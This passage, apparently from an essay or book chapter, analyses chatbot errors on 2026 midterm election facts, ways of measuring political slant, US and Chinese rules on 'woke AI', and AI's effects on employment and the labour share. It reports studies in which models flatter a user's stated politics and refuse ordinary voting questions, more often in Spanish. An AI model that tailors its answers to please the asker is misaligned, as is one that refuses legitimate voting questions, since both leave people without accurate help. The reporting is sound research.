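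Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a large test of AI answers to election questions before the American midterms. A contractor for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit founded by Page Gardner, entered common Google searches word for word into seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, two AI features of Google Search, and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The questions covered 63 close races and produced 151,872 answers.

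In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied more by service than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. These were interim results, and the nonprofit planned a final report for early November, with a full data set expected to hold more than 300,000 answers.

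An earlier study, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, was more encouraging. It found factual errors in 6.9 per cent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's in late 2025, and none from either in early 2026. The answers were still often incomplete, and the services did not reliably send voters to their state's election website. The two studies' results may differ because they used different questions, months apart, and because States United did not test Claude or Copilot, which produced three quarters of the clear errors in the autumn test.

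Anthropic responded by having Claude draw on state-by-state voting data collected by the organisation Democracy Works, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). That report dates from 15 October, so some of the October errors may predate the change. Either way, this is an ordinary correction, because Republicans and Democrats would agree on the right date.

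Errors can still affect some groups more than others. When Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner's contractor asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 per cent ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English. The difference is political in the sense that concerns power, because it leaves Spanish speakers with less help in voting, although nothing suggests that anybody planned it.

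### Fabricated polls and cheap text

Sometimes the model accurately reports a worthless source. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. By then several respected poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*'s, had picked up its numbers, and one later removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) found in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* that chatbots had also drawn on the polls in their answers about 15 races.

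Wedgewood is weak evidence that AI is flooding the world with bad text. The polls fooled experienced humans first, and one exposed pollster isn't enough to estimate how many others there are. But the case illustrates how this could happen. Generative AI would let one person write press releases for twenty imaginary pollsters in an afternoon. A chatbot that found them could merge them into one paragraph, and a reader would have trouble noticing that the sources were new and had no track record.

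Choosing sources more carefully is the obvious defence, but it gives power to whoever chooses them. Across the seven services, 17 per cent of citations went to local and regional news, 10.8 per cent to national news, 6 per cent to social media and 4.6 per cent to campaign websites. In October the services sharply reduced their use of social media, and campaign websites then received about two and a half times as many citations as all social platforms combined. Readers may well consider this an improvement, but a handful of companies changed what counted as a source on 63 elections weeks before the vote.

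### What political quizzes measure

Researchers often measure a chatbot's political slant by giving it a quiz written for people. In late 2025 Brookings gave two such quizzes to seven chatbots. In the Political Compass Test, respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and are placed on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Pew Research's 16-question Political Typology Quiz sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The Brookings researchers asked each question three times, in a new chat each time, and kept the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they pressed it up to five times.

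The mainstream systems were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. When they answered, they mostly leaned left, as in earlier studies. Brookings found no sign that companies other than xAI had shifted their chatbots to suit the new government. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz, so Musk's edits had not made it consistently conservative.

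The other two chatbots came from conservative social networks. Arya, from the network Gab, landed in Pew's most right-wing group, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 per cent of the 80 questions and sometimes scrambled its words, writing "ly agreeStrong" for "strongly agree". Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity's technology, and citing different outlets evidently did not change its answers.

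Gemini refused every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version and, when pressed, sometimes answered that it was picking an option arbitrarily. Nearly all the chatbots declined to rate the two parties or gave both 50 out of 100, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

Motoki and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer Pew survey questions as an average, a left-wing and a right-wing American, 200 times each with the questions in random order, and compared the results with a real Pew survey. Across 19 questions, they regressed the simulated average American's answers on those of real left-wing Americans and got a slope of 0.75. For real average Americans, the slope was 0.45. So GPT-4's simulated average American was further left than real average Americans are. The estimate is rough (the standard error on the first slope is 0.16, about half the gap), and GPT-4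 is an old model. When GPT-4 wrote free text, the direction of the slant varied by theme, and it leaned right on American military supremacy.

This result partly reflects error. When asked what an average American thinks, GPT-4 gave wrong answers, and comparing them with Pew's survey can show how far off they were. Measuring GPT-4's own slant would require the answers it gives when it isn't told to answer as someone else.

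Quizzes that test chatbots for political slant have serious weaknesses, the first being that people rarely ask chatbots such questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.5 per cent of the American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share about elections passed 5 per cent on Election Day. Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. If slant sways votes anywhere, it's probably in contests like these, which no quiz covers.

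Scoring is another problem. The Political Compass keeps its formula secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random answer sheets. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Each economic answer therefore counts for more, and random answers make the economic score vary much more than the social one.

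They then gave the test to eight open models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, in 300 different set-ups that varied the language, the instructions and the order of the options, among other things. If $C$ is a model's score on one axis and $s$ is a set-up, the total variation in the score splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

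A model's score on a political quiz can vary even when the set-up stays fixed, because the model does not always choose the same answer. Its average score can also move when the set-up changes. A researcher who gives the quiz once, with one wording, can't estimate either kind of variation. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but wording, language and answer format all moved the score considerably. Averaging over the set-ups also puts a model that answers at random in the exact centre of the chart, where it looks like a moderate. A score near the centre can therefore mean that a small model did not understand the questions.

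The largest problem is that models' answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six leading models with the Political Compass, Pew's typology and a large set of Pew survey questions, collecting 30,990 responses. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 per cent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

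Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models assume an unidentified questioner wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The imbalance may arise partly because a model that already agrees with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move further left. But that doesn't explain why one sentence about the user could push all six models to the Republican side of the midpoint on these questions.

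Models do start with a left lean, as Törnberg and Schimmel insist, but a conservative who mentions their politics may never see it. They may get flattery instead, and so may a progressive, in which case neither hears much that they don't already believe.

### Tests that swap the sides

AI companies have built tests closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another model grades each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as its own or amplifying the user's anger. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

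OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. But most of those answers are about non-political subjects, such as recipes or spreadsheets. On Claude, about 5.75 per cent of American conversations touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar and the bias occurs only in those conversations, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.17 per cent. That's still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and a grader it built.

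Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of matched requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. The pairs cover 150 topics. A grader checks whether the two answers show equal depth, engagement and evidence, so a model fails if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

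Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, an obvious reason for suspicion. But GPT-5, as a substitute grader, agreed with it on 92 per cent of the pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. Where the two models disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Brookings complains that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests lack transparency. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, since Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions for others to run.

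Grok's 96 per cent result came months after Musk's edit, and Brookings had found Grok moving to the right. Both results can be true, because a model may write equally good essays for either party on request and still name falling birth rates when asked about the biggest threat to civilisation. Paired requests test how a model serves people who already know what they want to argue, but are much less useful for learning how it answers people who don't.

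There is less evidence from newer tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models scored 99 per cent for even-handedness in October 2026. In its own rerun, with a grader from outside Anthropic, two Claude models passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. The site is run by machines and its sample is tiny, so this result is at most a hint. *PoliticsBench* (2026) offers 20 role-played political scenarios with four stages each, which should catch slant that appears only as a conversation goes on, whereas Anthropic's 2025 test scored a single reply to a single short request.

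### Governments and "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into their output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

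The neutrality principle hardly reaches the left lean that the quizzes measure, because a slant that a model picked up from Reddit is not intentional. A company that does build in a viewpoint can apparently comply by disclosing it. But according to Brookings, the order's definition of ideological bias includes the concepts of unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, and many sociologists would call at least some of these findings. An official who applied that definition strictly could penalise a model under the neutrality principle for reporting research that the order's other principle requires it to respect.

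The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Sellers must supply a usage policy, a summary of how the developers built and tested the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may ask for more, including system prompts, filters, bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

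The rules exempt national security systems and models under free, open-source licences, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems and to check the open-source models. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

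Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Some took longer to pass the rules on. For example, the Department of Energy's instructions to its contracting officers, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), are dated 8 May. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. So far they look more like a paperwork requirement than censorship, but a government can influence companies without cancelling a contract. Fortune (2025) described AI companies as having to deal with both the new rules and the business risk of being accused of bias.

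China's government has gone much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, not only the software that officials buy. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power. Services that could sway public opinion must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must also make their output more accurate, so the Chinese rules, like the American ones, combine a demand for truth with a demand about ideology. The main difference is that a Chinese company that fails its review can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public at all, while an American company that fails the federal test can still sell to everyone except the government.

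### Is neutrality possible?

Drawing on a June 2025 study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Brookings argues that true neutrality is unattainable because training data carry biases, users bring their own political signals, and even a moderate position is a position. Any answer to the border question, for example, has to choose what to put first, how much space to give it and what to call the people crossing the border. Each of the terms "illegal immigrants", "undocumented migrants" and "asylum seekers" suits someone's political position. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because it suggests to a user who asks about costs that the subject is improper.

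Defenders of even-handedness can accept all of this. No judge is perfectly impartial, but we can still tell a fair judge from one who lets only the prosecution speak. The Stanford researchers recommend approximations of neutrality, such as presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling an answer as non-neutral. The gap between 66 and 97 per cent on the same test also suggests that some models are more slanted than others.

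This reply has a weakness, because a tester can swap the sides only after somebody has defined them. Anthropic's pairs mostly follow American party politics, which has two sides. In a country with eight parties, the tester must first choose whether to give them equal or proportional space, as in the Swedish case discussed earlier.

Someone must also decide which questions to treat as having more than one side. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to be factually accurate about everything. Under those rules, Claude should answer the question of whether vaccines cause autism with the evidence, not with an essay for each side, which seems right. But people who reject the evidence also reject the claim that there is a consensus. Developers therefore have to decide what separates plain error from slant, and sometimes the dispute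 is about that decision.

I think premise 2 survives this, in a modest form.

 

Developers can't avoid favouring some answers, but they can favour them more or less evenly, and outsiders can check.

### What another owner, design or law would change

A better design would largely stop chatbots from giving voters wrong deadlines, whoever owned the model. Connecting a chatbot to an up-to-date list of election rules costs little, and States United found no factual errors in its second round. A law could speed up the fix by making companies liable for misleading voters, and could require answers in Spanish to be as good as those in English. None of this is a reason to call the technology inherently political.

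Easily generated text is a harder problem to fix. A new owner for OpenAI or Google would not stop someone who runs an open model at home from inventing pollsters. Laws against fabricated polls would deter identifiable firms with reputations to protect, and few others. Better selection of sources would protect people who use careful chatbots, but it would also give the companies that run them more say over which newspapers and campaigns voters hear from.

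Slant would remain under any owner, design or law, because somebody still has to decide how to answer the border question. But a different owner, design or law can change who decides and whether anyone else can object. Musk changed Grok overnight because an answer annoyed him. The Apertus team published its charter, so a Swiss voter who dislikes a principle can at least find it and complain. The American rules push sellers some way towards that openness, while the Chinese ones put the state's values into the answer. A person who downloads an open model and retrains it can escape all these authorities, but must then choose what the model should say about the border or keep the choices of whoever trained it.

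## Who loses work and who keeps the gains

Premise 3 of the argument in steps claims that generative AI takes over tasks that people were paid to do and that it changes who keeps the gains. These claims need separate evidence, because a company could replace half its staff and pass the whole saving on to its customers, or retain all its staff and keep the gains for itself.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

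Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest. For example, a translation agency might charge £300 to translate a manual. If its staff spend four hours on the first draft and six on other work, such as checking technical terms and talking to the client, then at £25 an hour the draft costs £100 and the other work £150. That leaves £50 for overheads and profit.

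Now suppose software can write the draft for £20. Each manual needs four hours less of human work, so if nothing else changed the agency would need 40 per cent less labour. But the agency can also cut its price, and cheaper translations may attract customers who used to go without. If $h$ is the hours of work in each manual, $p$ the price and $L$ the total hours of work, then

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{h_1}{h_0}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

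where the subscripts mean before (0) and after (1), and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the agency passes on the full saving of £80, the price falls to £220. With an elasticity of 1, total hours still fall by about 18 per cent. With an elasticity of 2.5 they rise by about 30 per cent, so the same software destroys work in one market and creates it in another. The break-even point is about 1.65.

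New tasks can also replace some of the lost hours. Somebody has to check the machine's draft for made-up sentences, and if that takes an hour per manual, a quarter of the lost work comes back. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in late 2024 and found that about 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. The share was 17 per cent where employers actively promoted chatbots. The new tasks included reviewing AI output and writing rules for AI use.

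Theory can't settle the net effect on employment. In translation, for example, nobody knows in advance how many more manuals people will want translated or how much checking the translations will need. The effect on pay is also uncertain, and depends on which tasks software takes over. If it takes over the routine tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise and may pay better, though fewer people will do it. Pay may fall if software takes over the expert tasks, because more people can do what is left. This may happen to translators, since writing the draft was arguably the expert part of their job.

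### Dividing a saving of £80

The software reduces the cost of a draft from £100 to £20, but it doesn't determine who gets the £80 saved. The table shows three possible outcomes, assuming a tax of 25 per cent on profits and 30 per cent on wages.

| Situation | Customers | Owners | Remaining staff | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rival agencies use the same software | £80 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
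| One agency has no rivals and its staff can't bargain | £0 | £60 | £0 | £20 |
| One agency has no rivals and its staff win half the saving | £0 | £30 | £28 | £22 |

In the first case, any agency that tried to keep the £80 would lose its clients to a cheaper one. In the other two, the price stays at £300, so no new customers arrive and the hours of work fall by 40 per cent. How the saving is divided therefore affects the number of jobs as well as who gets the money.

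The software supplier could also take a large part of the gains. It charges £20 in this example, but if the agency had nowhere else to buy a draft, the supplier could charge £90 and the agency would still save money. Open models limit what the supplier can charge, because an agency can run one itself.

The person who used to write the drafts gets nothing in any of the three cases. Even when the staff bargain successfully, only those who still work there benefit.

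### Few employers report cutting staff

So far most employers say that AI has not changed how many people they employ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 2026. Its report *The employment impact of AI*, published in December, covers 14 countries and finds no widespread displacement, but greater risks for early-career and low-skilled workers and for staff of large employers. In its account of the results, *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 39 per cent of employers that used AI had added staff over the year and 11 per cent had cut them. AI did not necessarily create those jobs, since growing companies may be more likely to buy AI.

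*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent but output by only 0.8 per cent, and so to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. As at the translation agency, though on a smaller scale, sales would grow more slowly than output per worker. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

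SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) discusses a YouGov poll of 1,250 workers that the American sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Polls like this miss graduates who went unhired because of AI, since they usually can't tell whether AI was the reason.

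### Young workers in exposed occupations

A drop in hiring can show up in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up (their "exposure") and divided them into five groups.

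Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, against 6 per cent for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The corresponding figure in July 2025 was 15 per cent.

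The 19 per cent figure measures a gap between two groups. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent. The gap came from weaker hiring rather than faster firing, as departures of young workers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere.

The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people used Claude mainly to do tasks for them, with no such decline where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously cause that difference.

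Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because of fewer hires. In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs their graduates used to take. According to the Census Bureau's summary, graduates of the most exposed majors had an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, although firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms.

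### Is AI the cause?

All of these studies compare exposed occupations with others, but the two groups differ in many ways. Workers in exposed occupations are mostly better educated, sit at desks and can work from home. Anything else that hurt office workers after 2022 would look much like an effect of AI.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) think something other than ChatGPT caused the decline in these jobs. Using American unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025, they found that the risk of claiming benefits in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and did not keep rising after it. The narrowing gap in risk between exposed and other occupations tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they accounted for the interest rate, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explained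 almost nothing more. They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

This objection is serious, but it is stronger against claims about unemployment than against the payroll results. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the group most at risk is largely absent from their main data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate for the youngest workers hardly changed. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, after interest rates had begun to fall. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but the boom had reversed by November 2022, and young workers' employment then fell about 17 percentage points below its old relative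 level.

Differences in education are a bigger problem for the payroll study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. They can't tell whether education is an alternative explanation for the gap or whether AI harms young graduates because it is good at what universities teach.

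The ADP sample also favours large firms. In the American Community Survey, a national government survey, the comparable gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, against 13.2 points in the ADP data. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used another government survey and found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two points to the rate, but that wider rate did not rise significantly either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that AI exposure does not appear to explain graduates' weak job market.

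Denmark provides the most direct test, because researchers there know which workplaces adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and compared the pay and hours of users and non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024 they found no detectable average effect on either, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that did not.

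That result counts against the simplest account, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors, but it doesn't rule out others. If manufacturers start translating their own manuals with a chatbot, agencies lose that work whether or not they use AI themselves, and a comparison of agencies would miss the effect. The records also stop at the end of 2024, before most employers had tried agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

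Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly hold intermediate positions. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) traced about half of the fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. The Dallas Fed sees only a slight effect on total unemployment. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers and only suggestive evidence of slower hiring of the young, although the company's chief executive has warned of large losses of entry-level jobs.

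### Translators, illustrators and photographers

We can learn little about freelancers from any of the large employment studies. ADP processes payrolls, the Danish registers record employees, and most self-employed people can't claim unemployment insurance, so a freelance illustrator can lose every commission without appearing in the data.

There is fairly good evidence that translators have lost work to software, starting before ChatGPT. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, which found that after Google Translate's mobile app launched, translator employment declined in the American local labour markets that used it more. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the general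 level. This fits the case in which software takes over the expert task.

Save the Creators, a campaign site, cites research finding that freelance translators' earnings on an online labour platform fell by 29.7 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The site also reports that the International Monetary Fund cut its number of translators and interpreters from 200 to 50. These examples are consistent with the labour market data, though campaigns tend to collect the worst cases.

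The evidence on artists comes mostly from surveys in which they report their own losses. In a 2024 survey of 787 members of Britain's Society of Authors, reported by WritersServices, a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI. In 2026 the design magazine Creative Boom surveyed 403 illustrators for its *Illustrator pricing in 2026*. About 60 per cent said that AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and a third of those said "significantly". But ZURB's *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common*, which summarises the survey, says that it can't separate the effect of AI from that of a year in which clients commissioned less.

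In Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, 58 per cent of the roughly 600 members of the Association of Photographers who replied said they had lost commissions to generative AI. Their average reported loss was about £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier. Only a fifth of the members replied, and those who had lost work had more reason to. But even if no other member had lost commissions, nearly 12 per cent of the whole membership would have, far more than the 3 per cent of American workers who reported losing a job.

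CREATe, a British research centre, found that visual artists' median income from self-employment fell by 47.5 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. Most of that decline came before AI pictures were on sale, so campaigners who blame today's low incomes entirely on AI are overstating the case. The earlier decline also left artists with few savings and little bargaining power when AI arrived.

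Some artists use the software without earning more. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* reports that exposure to AI is associated more with changes in artists' hours than in their earnings. This may be because clients respond to faster work by asking for more versions.

### Profits, pay and national income

AI could change who keeps the gains even if it destroyed no jobs. The most quoted figure is the labour share, the part of national income paid to employees as wages and benefits. The International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that it was 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929.

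The share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour, because

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay per hour}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

once both are in the same prices. If income rises from 100 to 110 and employees' pay rises from 50 to 54, workers are 8 per cent better off and their share still falls to 49.1 per cent. A falling share shows that others gained more, but not that employees became poorer.

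The labour share can also fall for reasons other than AI. In America it has drifted down since about 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms. National income includes tariffs, so a rise in tariffs can reduce the employees' share without any company automating anything. Even AI can lower the share without displacing workers. A chip maker's record profits from data centre construction raise the owners' share of income, whether or not anybody loses a job to AI. The measure also leaves out freelancers' earnings, so it doesn't include the losses of the photographers and illustrators.

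The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so AI had produced no obvious surge. Even a surge would mean only that there was more to divide, because productivity figures don't measure who gets the gains.

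The value of AI companies seems to be the most dramatic evidence of gains for owners. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Early shareholders became richer, but a share price reflects the profits investors expect, and national income doesn't include rises in share prices. Some of those expected profits may come from new products rather than from other people's wages.

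OpenAI is not yet profitable. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In the translation example, investors are currently paying part of the cost of the cheap draft, so customers gain more than they would from the software alone. Customers would lose some of that gain if suppliers later raised prices to recover the money.

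In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They estimated a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth where people used AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains by holding down pay, but their data cover wages and employment, not profits. The wage result also needs confirmation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other workers, and the Danish study found no difference in earnings.

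About 85 per cent of chatbot users in the Danish study said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, and their pay did not rise. If they did get more done, the benefit presumably went to their employers or the employers' customers. Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation were an exception. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employees', but there were too few of them to change the average.

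### Remedies in dispute

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that in late 2024, 64 per cent of a comparison group in the United States, Germany and Italy wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, although parties had taken no strong positions. The remedies they offered people ranged from a tax on robots to education and a universal income. Americans' fears about their own jobs have since started to differ by party, and Bloom and Makridis (2026) found a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026 in *The Politics of AI*.

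**Retraining** has support from governments and international bodies, partly because nobody has to give up the gains. The OECD (2026) wants employers, workers and governments to share responsibility for it. In March 2026 the European Union was planning a Quality Jobs Act covering training and fair job transitions, but *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) notes that the plan mostly meant enforcing existing protections. Retraining suits a clerk whose tasks have disappeared better than a new graduate who has already spent several years training and can't find a first job. But Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do got jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, so studying an exposed subject isn't necessarily a mistake.

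**Bargaining over the use of AI** has produced the most concrete results, above all in Hollywood. Under the agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, studios could not require writers to use AI, had to tell them when material was AI-generated, and could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won its members the right to consent and be paid when studios make digital replicas of them. Studios also had to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to replace a human performer with a wholly synthetic one.

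These agreements changed who benefits from the software while leaving it legal, but they are hard to copy. Most illustrators and translators are independent contractors, and American competition law can treat contractors who set their fees together as a price-fixing cartel. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that a British coalition, which includes the Society of Authors and the actors' union Equity, has instead asked the government to protect creators. Consultation may help in ordinary workplaces too. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, based on OECD surveys from 2022, links training and worker consultation with better outcomes for workers, though this may be because good employers do more of both.

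**Requiring notice of AI layoffs** has some support in both American parties. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report job losses caused by AI to the Department of Labor. New York State had already added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Better data would be useful, but companies have reasons to report inaccurately. Some would rather hide the role of AI, and others may blame AI for cuts they made because they had hired too many people, a practice known as "AI washing". If AI mainly leads employers to hire fewer young people, a law about layoffs will also miss most of its effect on jobs.

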